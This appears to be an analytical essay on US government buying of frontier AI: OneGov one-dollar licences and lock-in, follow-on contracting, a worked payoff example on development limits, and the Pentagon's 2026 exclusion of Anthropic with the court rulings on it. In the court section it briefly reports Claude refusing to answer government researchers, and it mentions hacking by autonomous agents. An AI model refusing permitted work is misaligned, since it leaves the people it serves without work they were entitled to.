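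She compares the deals with "buying-in", a practice covered by section 3.501 of the Federal Acquisition Regulation. A company buys in when it offers a price below its expected costs and plans to recover the loss later through changes to the contract or overpriced follow-on work. The regulation does not ban low offers, but it directs contracting officers to stop the company from recovering its losses in these ways. It also recommends obtaining price commitments for as much of the programme as practical.

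Whether the one-dollar licences fit this definition depends partly on what the suppliers expected, which outsiders can only guess. The suppliers were open about wanting paying customers. In August 2025 FedScoop reported that, according to OpenAI, agencies would have to sign a paid agreement after the first year or lose access. But the government had not committed to giving any of these companies a second contract, and a developer may have accepted a loss for the publicity or to keep a rival out. Tillipman's comparison works better as a warning about incentives than as an accusation that anyone broke a rule.

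Her more original argument is about habits. A traditional software customer gets stuck because its data is in a format that no other product can read. Tillipman accepts that the AI deals may not create this technical lock-in. She worries instead about staff who have built their routines around one assistant, offices that have connected it to their workflows, and agencies that can no longer do the work another way in-house. She told a webinar that moving to a rival is "just such a pain" and that she would weep if she had to destroy the Claude account that holds her own projects.

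If she is right, the low price causes the harm because it lets millions of people acquire these habits before anyone has decided whether the product is worth buying. Agencies then have less power to refuse a price increase, and she wrote that the leverage they have today "will not survive renewal."

Some of these habits would probably have formed without the one-dollar licences, since civil servants can also become attached to ChatGPT by using it at home. FedScoop cites a Thomson Reuters study in which 27 per cent of government professionals reported using AI tools that their organisation had not approved. FedScoop warns that if the licences end, staff who lose an approved tool may turn to an unapproved one. The finding also suggests that much of the demand comes from outside the official programme.

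### How the first renewals went

GSA defends the one-dollar licences by saying that agencies needed a trial. Laura Stanton, the acting commissioner of its Federal Acquisition Service, said that agencies wanted to try new technology "before committing to a lengthy acquisition", and that paying by use was the logical next step. On paper, the new agreements make it easy to stop, because an agency that sends no tokens owes nothing. GSA also denies that OneGov creates lock-in. Agencies choose their own products and must still follow the normal ordering rules, which include getting quotes and documenting that competitors had a fair opportunity.

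This answers the contractual part of Tillipman's worry better than the part about habits. An agency with no minimum spend is free to leave, but it may stay out of habit. Still, there is some evidence that the trials strengthened agencies' bargaining position. According to FedScoop's *GSA official on OneGov AI deals*, Smeltzer said that some agencies had used the offers to negotiate their own contracts outside GSA. At the same event, a NASA procurement official, Geoffrey Sage, called AI a "necessity" and said that OneGov had helped to "prove value". His remarks could describe either a successful trial or the beginning of dependence, which are hard to tell apart from outside.

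The autumn renewals were better for agencies than the original terms had suggested. Google's offer was due to end on 30 September 2026, and Carahsoft's *Transform Agency Operations with Google Gemini for Government through GSA OneGov* had told customers that they "must renew at a per user price" afterwards. FedScoop's *Google again extends GSA OneGov deal for Gemini* reported that Google instead extended the 47-cent price to mid-November and then to the end of February 2027. Anthropic's one-dollar offer was also extended, from 10 August to 30 September and then to 31 October. OpenAI did raise its price, but to half its commercial token rates, with no licence fee.

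Tillipman and Smeltzer were right that prices would rise, but the loss of leverage has not yet appeared. Competition is the most likely explanation, because no supplier could safely demand full price in October while Gemini, Grok and Perplexity each cost an agency less than 50 cents. Suppliers may also be waiting until the discounts end in December 2028 and January 2029. By then agencies will have had more than three years to build their work around these products, and a supplier could exploit their dependence more easily.

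The winter of 2026–27 should provide a better test. Until the end of February, an agency can pay for ChatGPT or Claude by the token or use Gemini for 47 cents. Agencies that move to Gemini will have shown that switching is easy. If most keep paying for ChatGPT or Claude, they may find it hard to switch, or they may just think those models are better. Interviews with the staff involved would help to tell which.

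The Department of Health and Human Services already seems to have a firm preference for Claude. The Vanguard USA's *GSA and Anthropic set 40% Claude discount under OneGov* (2026) relays a report by the trade publication Nextgov that the department intended to award a contract for Claude without competition. That would be consistent with lock-in, since the department would be giving up its chance to play one supplier against another. But the department also uses Google's Gemini for government services, according to FedScoop, so it may have found that Claude does one job better and Gemini another. A buyer that chooses suppliers for quality may care more about getting the next model than one that stays with a supplier out of habit.

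### The protest and the proposed remedies

Ask Sage, a competitor whose platform the Army uses for language models, filed protests against the ChatGPT and Claude deals on 15 August 2025, within days of their announcement. Its chief executive, Nicolas Chaillan, said that the dollar covered only the ordinary user interfaces and that agencies would have to pay regular fees for the secure models. He told Washington Technology that the offer "can't be used in any meaningful way" (*Protest hits GSA’s $1-a-year agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic*, 2025).

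Chaillan then filed a third protest, against the Google agreement. Washington Technology's *Ask Sage protests a third OneGov AI agreement* (2025) lists the grounds common to all three protests, including failure to meet federal security requirements, breach of the rules on pricing commercial products, avoidance of competition and potential lock-in. Ask Sage sells agencies access to AI models, so a nearly free ChatGPT threatened its business. But Tillipman, who did not have that commercial interest, made a similar complaint about lock-in seven months later.

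The protests never produced a ruling on any of this, so they support neither side on pricing or lock-in. GAO's *Ask Sage, Inc* (2025), the 18 December decision on ChatGPT, dismissed the case because GSA had made the deal by modifying Carahsoft's existing schedule contract, and GAO does not review how agencies administer contracts. Washington Technology's *GAO dismisses protests challenging GSA's $1 Gen AI pacts* (2025) reports that GAO also found Ask Sage was not an "interested party", since it was not a direct bidder for the contract. The outcome shows that GSA can add a government-wide AI offer to a reseller's contract with little risk that a rival will get the terms reviewed through a GAO protest.

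Tillipman proposes putting more of the protection into the agreements themselves. Suppliers would commit in advance to the price that follows a promotion, and agencies would limit pilots so that a trial does not spread through the whole organisation by default. Agencies would also track how dependent they were becoming. GSA would require suppliers to publish their terms for the full life of the product, including renewal, as a condition of joining OneGov. Tillipman stresses timing throughout, because a customer can get exit rights far more easily before adopting a product than afterwards.

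The second-phase agreements partly address the problem. Agencies now know their discount for more than two years instead of one, and they can leave without a penalty, but they still do not know what they will pay in 2029. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, reports that GSA has separately proposed a standard clause for AI contracts whose aims include guaranteeing portability and preventing lock-in. A right to take data elsewhere would make a move technically easier, but several thousand employees would still have to change their habits.

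Tracking dependence may be the most useful of her proposals, and it would cost little. An agency could record which tasks its staff hand to a model, how long the work would take without it, and whether a second supplier's model could do it as well. It could also record which tasks current models have failed at.

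## Why would a customer want more capable models, and not just working ones?

A list of tasks that current models fail at would be the most direct evidence that a government needs better ones. Without such lists, the reasons are less direct. A government's contracts may require the newest model, its rivals may be improving too, and its staffing plans may assume progress. It may also expect prices to fall, or fear that its suppliers will go out of business if growth stops.

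### Contracts that call for the newest model

The Pentagon could still meet its 30-day model parity rule if frontier models stopped improving, and the military already struggles to keep up with the current pace of improvement. Courtney (2026), a Navy engineering officer, writes in *The AI Acquisition Nexus* that security approval usually takes three to six months or longer in the Army, Navy and Air Force. Courtney adds that approval for the Army's office network does not extend to devices in the field, and that one service's test results have no formal weight with another. Epoch AI's index gets a new leader about every seven weeks, so the lead changes roughly two to four times during a three-to-six-month wait.

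If developers stopped releasing new models tomorrow, an office six months behind would keep getting better models for another six months. A short pause would do it no harm at first and would let it catch up. GovCIO Media & Research reported that the Pentagon's Emil Michael promised to "match the velocity of America's AI industry", a goal that would be easier to meet if the industry slowed down.

This argument weakens as approvals get faster. Courtney proposes a 72-hour automated check for low-risk tools such as chatbots and a 15-day review for work such as logistics. Both would fit within the 30 days. Autonomous weapons and targeting systems would still go through the full process.

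### Rivals who also improve

In the Department of War's January 2026 memorandum, Hegseth writes much more about rivals than about work that current models can't do. He refers to an "AI arms race" and wants updates to reach troops "faster than the enemy can adapt". Annett and Giordano (2026) describe the same pressure in *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*, an essay from the National Defense University. Other states are planning for "intelligentized warfare", they write, and American forces feel they must adopt AI faster to remain a credible deterrent.

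Worry about a rival's better models is a strong motive, but buying AI does little to create it. A country with no AI contracts would have the same worry, perhaps more than one that had them. Purchases might add to it, since a military that plans operations with a model has more reason to care when an enemy's model is better.

A government can also want to stay ahead of its rivals without wanting frontier models to improve. Hegseth claims that the United States already leads its adversaries in integrating AI, and that no other military can replicate its two decades of operational data. If he is right, a freeze on new models that both sides kept to would shift the competition towards integration and data, where the United States is strong. But he also counts computing power and model innovation among its advantages, and a freeze would make those less valuable.

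### Staffing plans and prices

An agency has the clearest stake in more capable models when its budget already counts on savings from them. Suppose an office of 100 people uses a model that does the work of 15, and its budget cuts 40 posts over three years because managers expect later models to do more. If models stopped improving, the office would lack 25 people's worth of work, even though its current model still worked.

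There is little public evidence of such plans. Hegseth expects AI tools to bring large gains in efficiency, but he sets no target in the memorandum for cutting posts, and he orders every part of the department to submit plans for hiring AI specialists. He also asks staff to redesign their work as it would have looked "if current AI technology existed when they were created". Someone who took that instruction literally could carry it out with today's models.

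Some of the seven Pace-Setting Projects may need more capable models than today's. One has the ambitious goal of turning intelligence into weapons within hours, and current models may well fall short of it. But Hegseth wanted a first demonstration of each project within six months, which suggests that he expected to begin with models that already existed or soon would. A budget that included savings from an unreleased model would be much better evidence of demand for more capable models.

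Price is a more ordinary reason to want new models, since an agency that pays by the token saves money when a newer model does the same work for less. The agency in the earlier example has a discounted bill of $600,000 a year, so a model at half the price would save it $300,000 a year, or $30 per employee. That saving would be welcome, but it is hardly a reason to take a position on an international agreement.

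Prices can also fall without the most capable models improving. Suppliers can undercut one another, chips can get cheaper, and developers can train smaller models to do what only the largest could do before. A limit on the most capable models would not interfere with most of this, but a ban on training any new model would.

Better models may raise the total bill, because customers find more for them to do. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026) reports that customers who had spent $100 on Claude a year earlier were spending about $900 by September 2026, even after allowing for those who left. A company may be happy with that increase if the work earns more than it costs, but an agency on a fixed budget has less room to spend more.

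### Would the suppliers fail?

A government might want growth to keep its suppliers solvent. If developers have made commitments that only rapid growth can pay for, a halt could bankrupt them and make even the working models unavailable. Anthropic's filing for a stock-market listing in October 2026 makes it possible to check this for one developer.

Part of the filing supports the fear. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reports that Anthropic's core business plan is to use AI to build better AI, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if it fails. The Indian Express cites a New York Times tally of Anthropic's agreements for computing power, chips and data centres, worth up to $807 billion over the coming decade, or about $81 billion a year if spread evenly. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, or about $67 billion at an annual rate.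 If revenue stayed at that rate and every agreement ran to its maximum, the agreements alone would cost more than Anthropic's entire revenue.

That is close to a worst case. Some of the agreements are conditional, and Anthropic has about $131 billion in hand, according to thezvi. Its operating loss fell to $693 million in the first half of 2026 from $2.14 billion a year earlier, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus*. Revenue could also keep rising without new models as more organisations adopt the existing ones. The number of customers spending at least $100,000 a year rose from about 950 to 11,900 in twelve months. Better models probably explain much of that increase, so a limit would slow growth but not necessarily stop it.

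If only one developer accepts the limit and stops training better models, it loses customers to those that continue. If all of them stop, none can gain an advantage with a better model, and each saves the cost of training the next one. Thezvi notes that Anthropic will slow down only as part of an industry-wide arrangement, which fits this reasoning.

### Who depends on whom?

Government purchases at anything like present levels could not rescue a developer that got into trouble. OpenAI's Pentagon agreement is capped at $200 million over two years, an average of $100 million a year. Sherwood News reported that the company's finance chief put its annualised revenue at over $20 billion in 2025, so the Pentagon's maximum is less than 0.5 per cent of the total. The roughly $2 million that the Pentagon has obligated, spread over two years, is about 0.005 per cent of annual revenue.

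Anthropic said in its prospectus that contracts with government agencies bring in less than 1 per cent of its annual revenue, according to Mint's *Anthropic warns government views of its AI could affect business*. Its five largest customers account for about 25 per cent, so each pays on average more than five times as much as all government agencies together. These figures may understate government use, since agencies also get Claude through cloud providers and resellers, and the president ordered federal agencies in February to stop using Anthropic's models. But the government's share would have to be many times larger for its orders to sustain the company.

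The government therefore depends financially on private investors and the developers' other customers, who pay to train models that the Pentagon gets for a few million dollars. Hegseth openly wants the military to draw on the "hundreds of billions" that private investors are putting into American AI. A government that gets models this cheaply may be reluctant to see the boom end. But losing cheap access to future models would harm it much less than losing the models it already uses.

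The developers depend on the government in a different way, because it can stop them selling to everyone else. Reuters' *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026) reports that a Commerce Department export restriction led Anthropic to disable Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for all customers in June, and that the department later lifted the restriction. A long suspension of that kind would probably hurt Anthropic more than losing all of its government contracts. Mint contrasts the company with SpaceX, which told investors that strong relationships with government agencies were critical to its business.

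### Repeat orders and the follow-on argument

Governments sometimes buy the next version of a product for reasons that have little to do with need. The political scientist James Kurth described one such pattern to Congress in the Joint Committee on Defense Production's *Defense Industrial Base* (1977). He counted nine major American production lines for military aircraft, missiles and spacecraft. When a line was about to finish a large contract, the government usually gave it another within about a year, and the new weapon was typically "structurally similar while technically superior" to the old one. Lockheed's missile division, for example, went from Polaris to Poseidon to Trident. Kurth called this the follow-on imperative, and thought it could explain 15 of the 17 major contracts between 1960 and 1977.

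He thought the cause was pressure on the Pentagon to keep large production lines going. Military officers saw these lines as a national resource, and the lines' managers, workers and bankers agreed. His best evidence was three contracts, for the F-111 fighter-bomber, the C-5A transport and the Apollo spacecraft. In each case, a selection board chose one company on technical grounds, but higher officials overruled the board and chose another.

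Jacques Gansler, a former Pentagon official who testified alongside Kurth, had a less cynical explanation. A company that is short of work puts its best people on the bid and offers an attractive price, so it may win on merit. He also noted that the Pentagon had recently denied Vertol a helicopter contract, although Vertol badly needed the business.

Later work disputes when the pattern held and who caused it. Sapolsky and Gholz argued in *End of the Line* (2014) that Cold War production lines "closed all the time" when they disappointed the armed services. In their account, Congress and the companies kept lines open with make-work projects only after the Cold War. In an earlier article, *Restructuring the U.S. Defense Industry*, they had blamed Congress's "pork barrel instincts" for surplus capacity.

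In *Why We Buy The Weapons We Do*, Kurth (1984) also considered his argument too limited to be a general theory. His counter-example was the programme for missiles with several separately aimed warheads, which he thought strategy and bureaucracy explained better. Yet the 15 contracts he had matched to the follow-on pattern in 1977 include three for such missiles (Minuteman III, Poseidon and Trident), so a contract can evidently fit the pattern and have another cause.

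The cause that Kurth proposed is mostly absent in frontier AI. Six of the aerospace companies he studied normally received about $1 billion or more a year from the government, in the dollars of the time, and their military production lines would have stood idle without it. A frontier developer would keep training new models for its other customers even if the Pentagon bought nothing.

Agencies may still place repeat orders without wanting a more capable model, because developers retire old ones. The government has to decide to buy a new bomber, but when a developer replaces a model, an agency moves to the successor just to keep working. From outside, this looks like a follow-on contract, but it is poor evidence that the agency wanted anything better.

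Gansler's remarks about habit fit AI more closely. He accepted that an institution that has had tanks will tend to study another tank. The Pentagon now has project leaders who must report monthly on how quickly they deploy AI. If developers stopped releasing models, those officials would have less to report, and they might oppose a slowdown for that reason alone. Buying AI would then have given particular offices, more than the government as a whole, a stake in its growth.

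Kurth also described a "bail-out" imperative, under which the government supports a weapons producer in financial trouble. In the 1970s Lockheed lost so much on an airliner that only government guarantees of its bank loans saved it from bankruptcy. A frontier developer with hundreds of billions of dollars in commitments might get similar help. But the government would mainly be protecting lenders, data-centre builders and the wider economy. As a customer, it would only need the existing models to keep running.

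### Reasons for a customer to want slower growth

A limit on new models would probably keep existing ones in service longer, and slower change would make testing easier. An assessment covers only the version officials tested, so they have to ask again whether each new version is safe to use. Congress has told the Pentagon to set up a team to develop common standards for assessing AI models, but Courtney expects the team's framework only by June 2027, too late for the Pace-Setting Projects already under way. At one change every seven weeks, the leader of Epoch AI's index could change about ten times between Hegseth's memorandum and June 2027.

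Weak testing harms the user first. Courtney warns that the military could field systems that work well in normal operation but are still "adversarially fragile", because neither the new security rules nor the Pentagon's testing manual requires testers to attack a model as an enemy would. He cites a 2025 finding by NIST, the government's standards institute, that attacks on AI systems were more numerous and more powerful than the available defences. Annett and Giordano add that competition can make an institution less patient with deep evaluation.

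More capable models could make such failures worse, particularly when they run as agents with access to other systems. Mint reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development after repeated accounts of hacking by autonomous AI agents. A government that runs many agents on its own networks has reason to worry about such hacking. Hegseth, however, believes that new models are becoming more robust as well as smarter. If so, a limit could leave the military with less reliable models for longer, unless the limit allowed developers to keep fixing the models in use.

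### A worked example

The argument therefore turns on how much a government values growth for its own sake, how much it cares about its rival, and how much it fears accidents. Suppose it scores each outcome like this:

Value = own growth + 3 × (own growth − rival's growth) − accident cost

This example uses invented numbers to score the outcome for a government on three terms. The first is the growth of its own models, which stands for the extra work that better models do. The second is its advantage over the rival, which this government weighs three times as heavily as the first. The third is a penalty for accidents, which is 12 for a side whose models grow and zero for a side whose models don't.

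| Outcome | Own growth | Rival's growth | Accident cost | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both sides grow | 10 | 10 | 12 | −2 |
| Both keep a limit | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The rival breaks the limit | 0 | 10 | 0 | −30 |
| The government breaks the limit | 10 | 0 | 12 | 28 |

A limit that both sides keep (scored 0) is slightly better for the government than a race (−2), but a limit that only the rival breaks (−30) is far worse. If the rival cheats with probability p, keeping the limit is worth −30p on average. That is better than a race only if p is below 2/30, so the government would have to be about 93 per cent sure that its rival will comply. Such confidence would be hard to justify without a good chance of catching the rival cheating, because a rival that scores outcomes in the same way gets 28 from cheating and 0 from complying.

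The example assumes that the rival's growth does no harm beyond the lost advantage. This makes limits look worse than they may be, since an accident with one country's AI could easily hurt another. Suppose each side's growth also lowers the other side's payoff by 6. A race is then worth −8 and a broken limit −36, so the government would accept a limit if the chance of cheating were no more than 8/36, or about 22 per cent.

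With no accident cost, a limit is never better than a race under the original formula. A race is worth 10 and a limit that both sides keep is worth 0, so the government would refuse a limit even if cheating were impossible. The rivalry term is zero whenever both sides grow equally, so the difference comes from the value of growth to the government as a user. A limit can be better only if the accident cost is greater than that value.

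The weight on rivalry matters once cheating is possible. If it were zero instead of 3, with the accident cost back at 12, the government would prefer the limit whatever its rival did. A government that was only a customer would therefore judge a limit by the value of better models and the damage they might cause, while one that cares about rivalry would also consider whether its rival will comply.

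This suggests asking governments whether they would accept a limit that they could be sure their rivals would keep. But a refusal would not prove that they were thinking as customers. A government that expected to grow by 10 while its rival grew by 8 would score the race at 10 + 6 − 12 = 4, and would turn down even such a limit because it expected to pull ahead. Hegseth may well see the race that way, since his stated aim is "Military AI Dominance".

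## What did the Pentagon's break with Anthropic show about dependence?

In 2026 the Pentagon gave up Claude, Anthropic's model, after the two sides failed to agree on how the military could use it. Removing it took a little over seven months, during a war in which the military was using Claude, and the work seems to have gone mainly to other frontier developers. The episode is the best test so far of how much a government depends on one supplier, but a much weaker test of whether a government could do without frontier models altogether.

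### One model on the classified networks

American intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude since 2024, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a version for national security work, through the platforms of Anthropic's partners. Anthropic went through 18 months of vetting before it received a Top Secret facility clearance.

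*Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*, a BBC report reprinted by MyJoyOnline, describes Anthropic as the first advanced AI company with tools in agencies doing classified work. For a time, the Pentagon apparently had no alternative for that work. In *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, Vincent (2026) quotes Under Secretary Emil Michael as saying the Pentagon had been "solely reliant on one model", which he called a mistake.

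Much of that reliance came through the Maven Smart System, the Pentagon's main platform for organising intelligence, which the technology company Palantir operates. Analysts used Maven to search satellite images and drone footage, the BBC's sources said. They then fed the data to Claude, and to other language models that may have been added later, for tasks such as identifying possible targets. Officials also used the system to write one-page briefs for their superiors. Because Claude was part of another company's product, the Pentagon could not remove it just by cancelling a subscription.

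### The two limits

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, and the Pentagon asked for the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. Both had been in Anthropic's usage policy for the Pentagon from the start. That policy already allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence.

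Anthropic had a different reason for each of the two limits. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably enough, given how grave a mistake could be. He also argued that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. A more reliable model would weaken the first objection, but a more capable one would probably strengthen the second.

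The Pentagon replied that the military, not a vendor, decides how to use its tools within the law. At a meeting on 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Amodei that Claude had "exquisite capabilities" and that Anthropic's concerns were "understandable". But he said other vendors had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department.

Michael gave a more practical reason in November. Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), a repost of an article about his CNBC interview, quotes him as saying that Anthropic's terms forbid battlefield management and weapons development, which are much of what defence contractors do. This is hard to reconcile with the court's finding that only two restrictions remained in dispute. He may have meant Anthropic's ordinary commercial terms.

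Hegseth ended the February meeting with an ultimatum. If Anthropic did not allow all lawful uses of Claude by 5 p.m. on 27 February, he would designate the company a supply chain risk, a legal finding that lets the Pentagon exclude a company's products from its contracts and subcontracts. Alternatively, he might invoke the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without the two limits. The second threat is some evidence that the Pentagon depended on Claude, since a customer has little reason to compel delivery of a product it can easily replace, though the threat may have been a bluff.

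### The designations of March 2026

Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, writing "We don't need it, we don't want it". In the same post he gave the Pentagon and similar agencies six months to phase it out, and threatened civil and criminal consequences if Anthropic did not help. Hegseth then announced the designation and barred military contractors from "any commercial activity" with the company. The United States and Israel attacked Iran a day later.

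Hegseth signed the formal designations of Anthropic as a risk to national security on 3 March, under two separate statutes. The next day, Michael sent Amodei new contract wording with the comment "I think we are very close here", so the Pentagon was still trying to buy Claude. On 5 March the Pentagon's chief information officer gave all its components 180 days to remove Anthropic's products.

Civilian agencies moved much faster than the Pentagon. The Office of Personnel Management blocked Claude at once, and the Treasury had removed Anthropic's models by the end of the following week. Staff at the Department of Health and Human Services received instructions on 2 March to "understand dependencies and identify potential alternatives", a sensible step that should have come earlier. Most of these agencies probably used Claude as an assistant in a separate window, so they could switch to another,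 whereas the Pentagon had to replace part of a larger system during a war.

### What the courts held

Anthropic challenged the two designations in two courts, and won in one.

The first statute, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, concerns the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled that Anthropic did not fit this definition. She reasoned that Congress had covert acts in mind, whereas Anthropic had openly refused a contract term. She also found that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for its public criticism, and the Fifth by giving it no chance to respond beforehand. The government conceded that Hegseth had no statutory basis for ordering contractors to stop all business with the company.

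Lin relied heavily on technical facts that the government did not dispute. A deployed Claude model does not change by itself, and Anthropic cannot see the Pentagon's prompts, alter the model or shut it down. The two limits were contractual promises that Anthropic had no technical means to enforce.

The second statute, 41 U.S.C. § 4713, is broader. According to a guide for contractors on the legal site Mondaq, it covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product, add unwanted functions or "otherwise manipulate" it. On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the designation under this law by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the definition depended "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to the Associated Press's *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026).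 He had no reason to doubt the company's good intentions, but Anthropic admitted that it trains restrictions into Claude, and the Pentagon could reasonably fear that a future restriction would block a task it needed.

By then the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could tamper with a model already in use, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. The majority thought it was enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory supply altered updates. It also relied on an incident in which Claude refused to answer government researchers. Lin had given this little weight, because the agency involved, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude and Anthropic had promptly worked to fix the problem.

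The majority saw no retaliation because, in its view, the Pentagon excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its advocacy, and a department may exclude a supplier for such a refusal. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), she would have required malicious intent under the second statute as well, which would have made the designation unlawful.

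On 13 October, Anthropic asked for a rehearing, arguing that the majority had turned a law about hostile foreign actors into one that could apply to every government contractor, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. The administration urged the full court on 18 November to refuse, as Foretek (2026) reported in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. The ruling may therefore not be final.

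Neither court gave a supplier the right to sell to the government on its own terms. Lin stressed that the Pentagon was free to choose another vendor, and objected only to it punishing Anthropic as well. After the D.C. Circuit's ruling, a supplier that insists on restrictions can lose both its direct contracts and its place in other companies' defence work. A Mondaq article warns that even ordinary training and safety guardrails could count as "manipulation" if they threaten to deny the government a function.

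The exclusion is still narrower than the one Hegseth announced. It applies to work on particular Pentagon contracts, and a contractor may keep using Claude in its other business. By 19 October the Pentagon had not posted the formal order that Steptoe considers necessary to apply the exclusion broadly.

Anthropic took a serious financial risk by refusing. Lin described its federal contracting business as significant, and the company told her court that the measures together might cost it billions of dollars in 2026, including at least half of its revenue from defence contractors and similar clients. Yet when it listed its shares in November, investors valued it at almost $2 trillion. A company that depended on defence contracts would have found it much harder to defend the two limits.

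### How far the switch got

On 10 September Michael told reporters "about 90%" of the classified work had moved to other suppliers. He said everything on Maven had moved "months ago" and the rest would follow by the end of the month. He did not say whether he was counting systems, users, tasks or something else, and 90% of each could be a very different amount of work.

The Pentagon told the BBC on 5 October that it "has ceased the use of Anthropic products". MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI After Court Upholds Supply Chain Risk* carried the same statement. The announcement came 220 days after Hegseth's order and more than five weeks after his six-month deadline. If Michael's figure and the October statement are both right, moving the last tenth of the classified work took at most 25 days, so it was probably not much harder than moving the rest.

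Several people familiar with the matter, however, told the BBC that the military was still using Claude a week before the announcement, for intelligence work and for operations against Iran. They said it was embedded in Maven, which conflicts with Michael's claim that Maven had moved months earlier. Some of them were former officials or contractors whose knowledge may have been out of date. But they spoke before the Pentagon said anything, and their account prompted the BBC to ask.

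Michael also made a narrower claim in November, when CNBC asked whether the Pentagon was using Claude at all. He said it was not using Claude for "war activities", for its supply chain or for the things Anthropic refuses to do, which does not rule out other uses. The Pentagon has probably finished most of the removal, but it is less certain to have stopped using every Anthropic product.

Seven months is also only a rough measure of how long a switch must take, because the Pentagon might have moved faster if it had not been at war, or if Michael had given up hope of a deal by early March. Lin's temporary block on the government's measures on 26 March may have slowed the work, although she left the Pentagon free to change suppliers. In April, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the second designation. It did not want judges to manage "how, and through whom," the Pentagon obtained "vital AI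 technology" during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

Lauren Kahn, a former defence official now at Georgetown University, told the BBC that the delay showed that such systems "are not just plug and play". Switching does take effort, but seven months is quick for a department that had spent 18 months vetting Anthropic for a clearance. The Pentagon could move that fast partly because OpenAI agreed to serve its classified networks on the day of the break, and more companies followed in May. If it had needed a supplier without a clearance, and the vetting had taken as long as Anthropic's, the switch would have taken well over a year.

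### What users lost and gained

Neither Michael nor the October statement gave a cost for the switch. Part of the cost fell on contractors and would not appear in the Pentagon's own spending on AI. Trade associations told Lin's court that their members faced terminated contracts and frozen partnerships, and that some had to re-engineer products they sold to the government. One of Anthropic's partners replaced Claude with a rival model so it could keep working under a contract with the Food and Drug Administration.

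Michael said the transition had "been great", and that troops on Maven liked the newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better than Anthropic" and found Grok much faster than both. He led the failed negotiations and wrote the memorandum justifying the designation, so he has a strong interest in calling the transition a success. His comparison may also be unfair to Claude, because the Pentagon had ordered its removal in March and may not have installed later versions. If so, troops were comparing a new model with one several months old, and their preference may reflect six months of progress across the industry more than a difference between companies.

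An official who spoke anonymously to Vincent was less happy. This person pays for Claude at home and claimed to finish in 20 minutes with it what takes four hours on government systems. The official blamed the model less than the platform, GenAI.mil, which offered no way to connect other software, build agents or work inside an email inbox. Access seems to have varied, since the Navy had photographed sailors in Hawaii learning to build agents on the platform in July. Better connections between existing models and other software might help this user more than a better model would.

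The most useful evidence would compare error rates and hours of work on the same tasks before and after the switch. Without that comparison, it seems fair to conclude that the military kept functioning, that some contractors paid for the change, and that outsiders cannot tell whether the intelligence got better or worse.

### Mythos and the White House

On 7 April, five weeks after the designations, Anthropic gave the government a new reason to want its models when it announced that it would deploy Claude Mythos Preview for defensive cybersecurity. It had briefed senior officials beforehand and later gave government partners access. On 17 April Amodei met senior White House officials to discuss working together, and Anthropic called the talks productive.

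According to news reports from about that time in the court record, civilian agencies were preparing to use Mythos, and NASA and the National Security Agency (NSA), which is part of the Pentagon, were beginning to deploy it. If the reports are right, the NSA was installing an Anthropic model while other parts of the Pentagon were removing Anthropic models under orders. Lin thought this was inconsistent with a real fear of sabotage.

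Michael explained in May that Mythos was "a separate national security moment" because of its particular ability to find and patch weaknesses in software. This is better evidence of demand for capability growth than the model parity rule, because an official named a task and said a particular new model suited it. The demand also persisted despite a lawsuit and a presidential ban.

The government could wish that no company had built Mythos and still insist on having it first once one had. A model that finds weaknesses for defenders can also find them for attackers, so Mythos's existence made the government's networks less safe and access to the model more valuable. The Commerce Department's June restriction on the later Mythos 5 suggests that the government wanted the capability for itself more than it wanted everyone to have it.

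Relations with the rest of the administration recovered unevenly. On 3 September the Pentagon reaffirmed its ban despite comments from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Curi wrote that the administration was not entirely in agreement about the company (*Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments*, 2026). Trump met Amodei twice in the week before the Pentagon announced that it had stopped using Claude, and called him "great" and "fantastic".

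GSA reversed itself more completely. On 27 February it had suspended Anthropic's models on USAi, its AI service for federal agencies. By August it had put Claude back on its list of government-wide offers, and in October it announced the 40 per cent discount. Lin's orders removed the legal obstacle but did not oblige any agency to buy. The Department of Health and Human Services, which had disabled Claude in March, was reportedly planning by autumn to buy it without competition. Some civilian agencies had evidently missed Claude, or at least thought it worth having again.

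### Replacing one supplier with others

The Pentagon was less locked in to Anthropic than the wartime use of Claude suggested, but it went to some trouble to keep using frontier AI. Hegseth ordered the company out, and the order was largely carried out within the year. He replaced it with OpenAI, Google and xAI, which also train frontier models, rather than sending analysts back to their pre-2024 methods or making them rely on a small model that the military could run and maintain itself.

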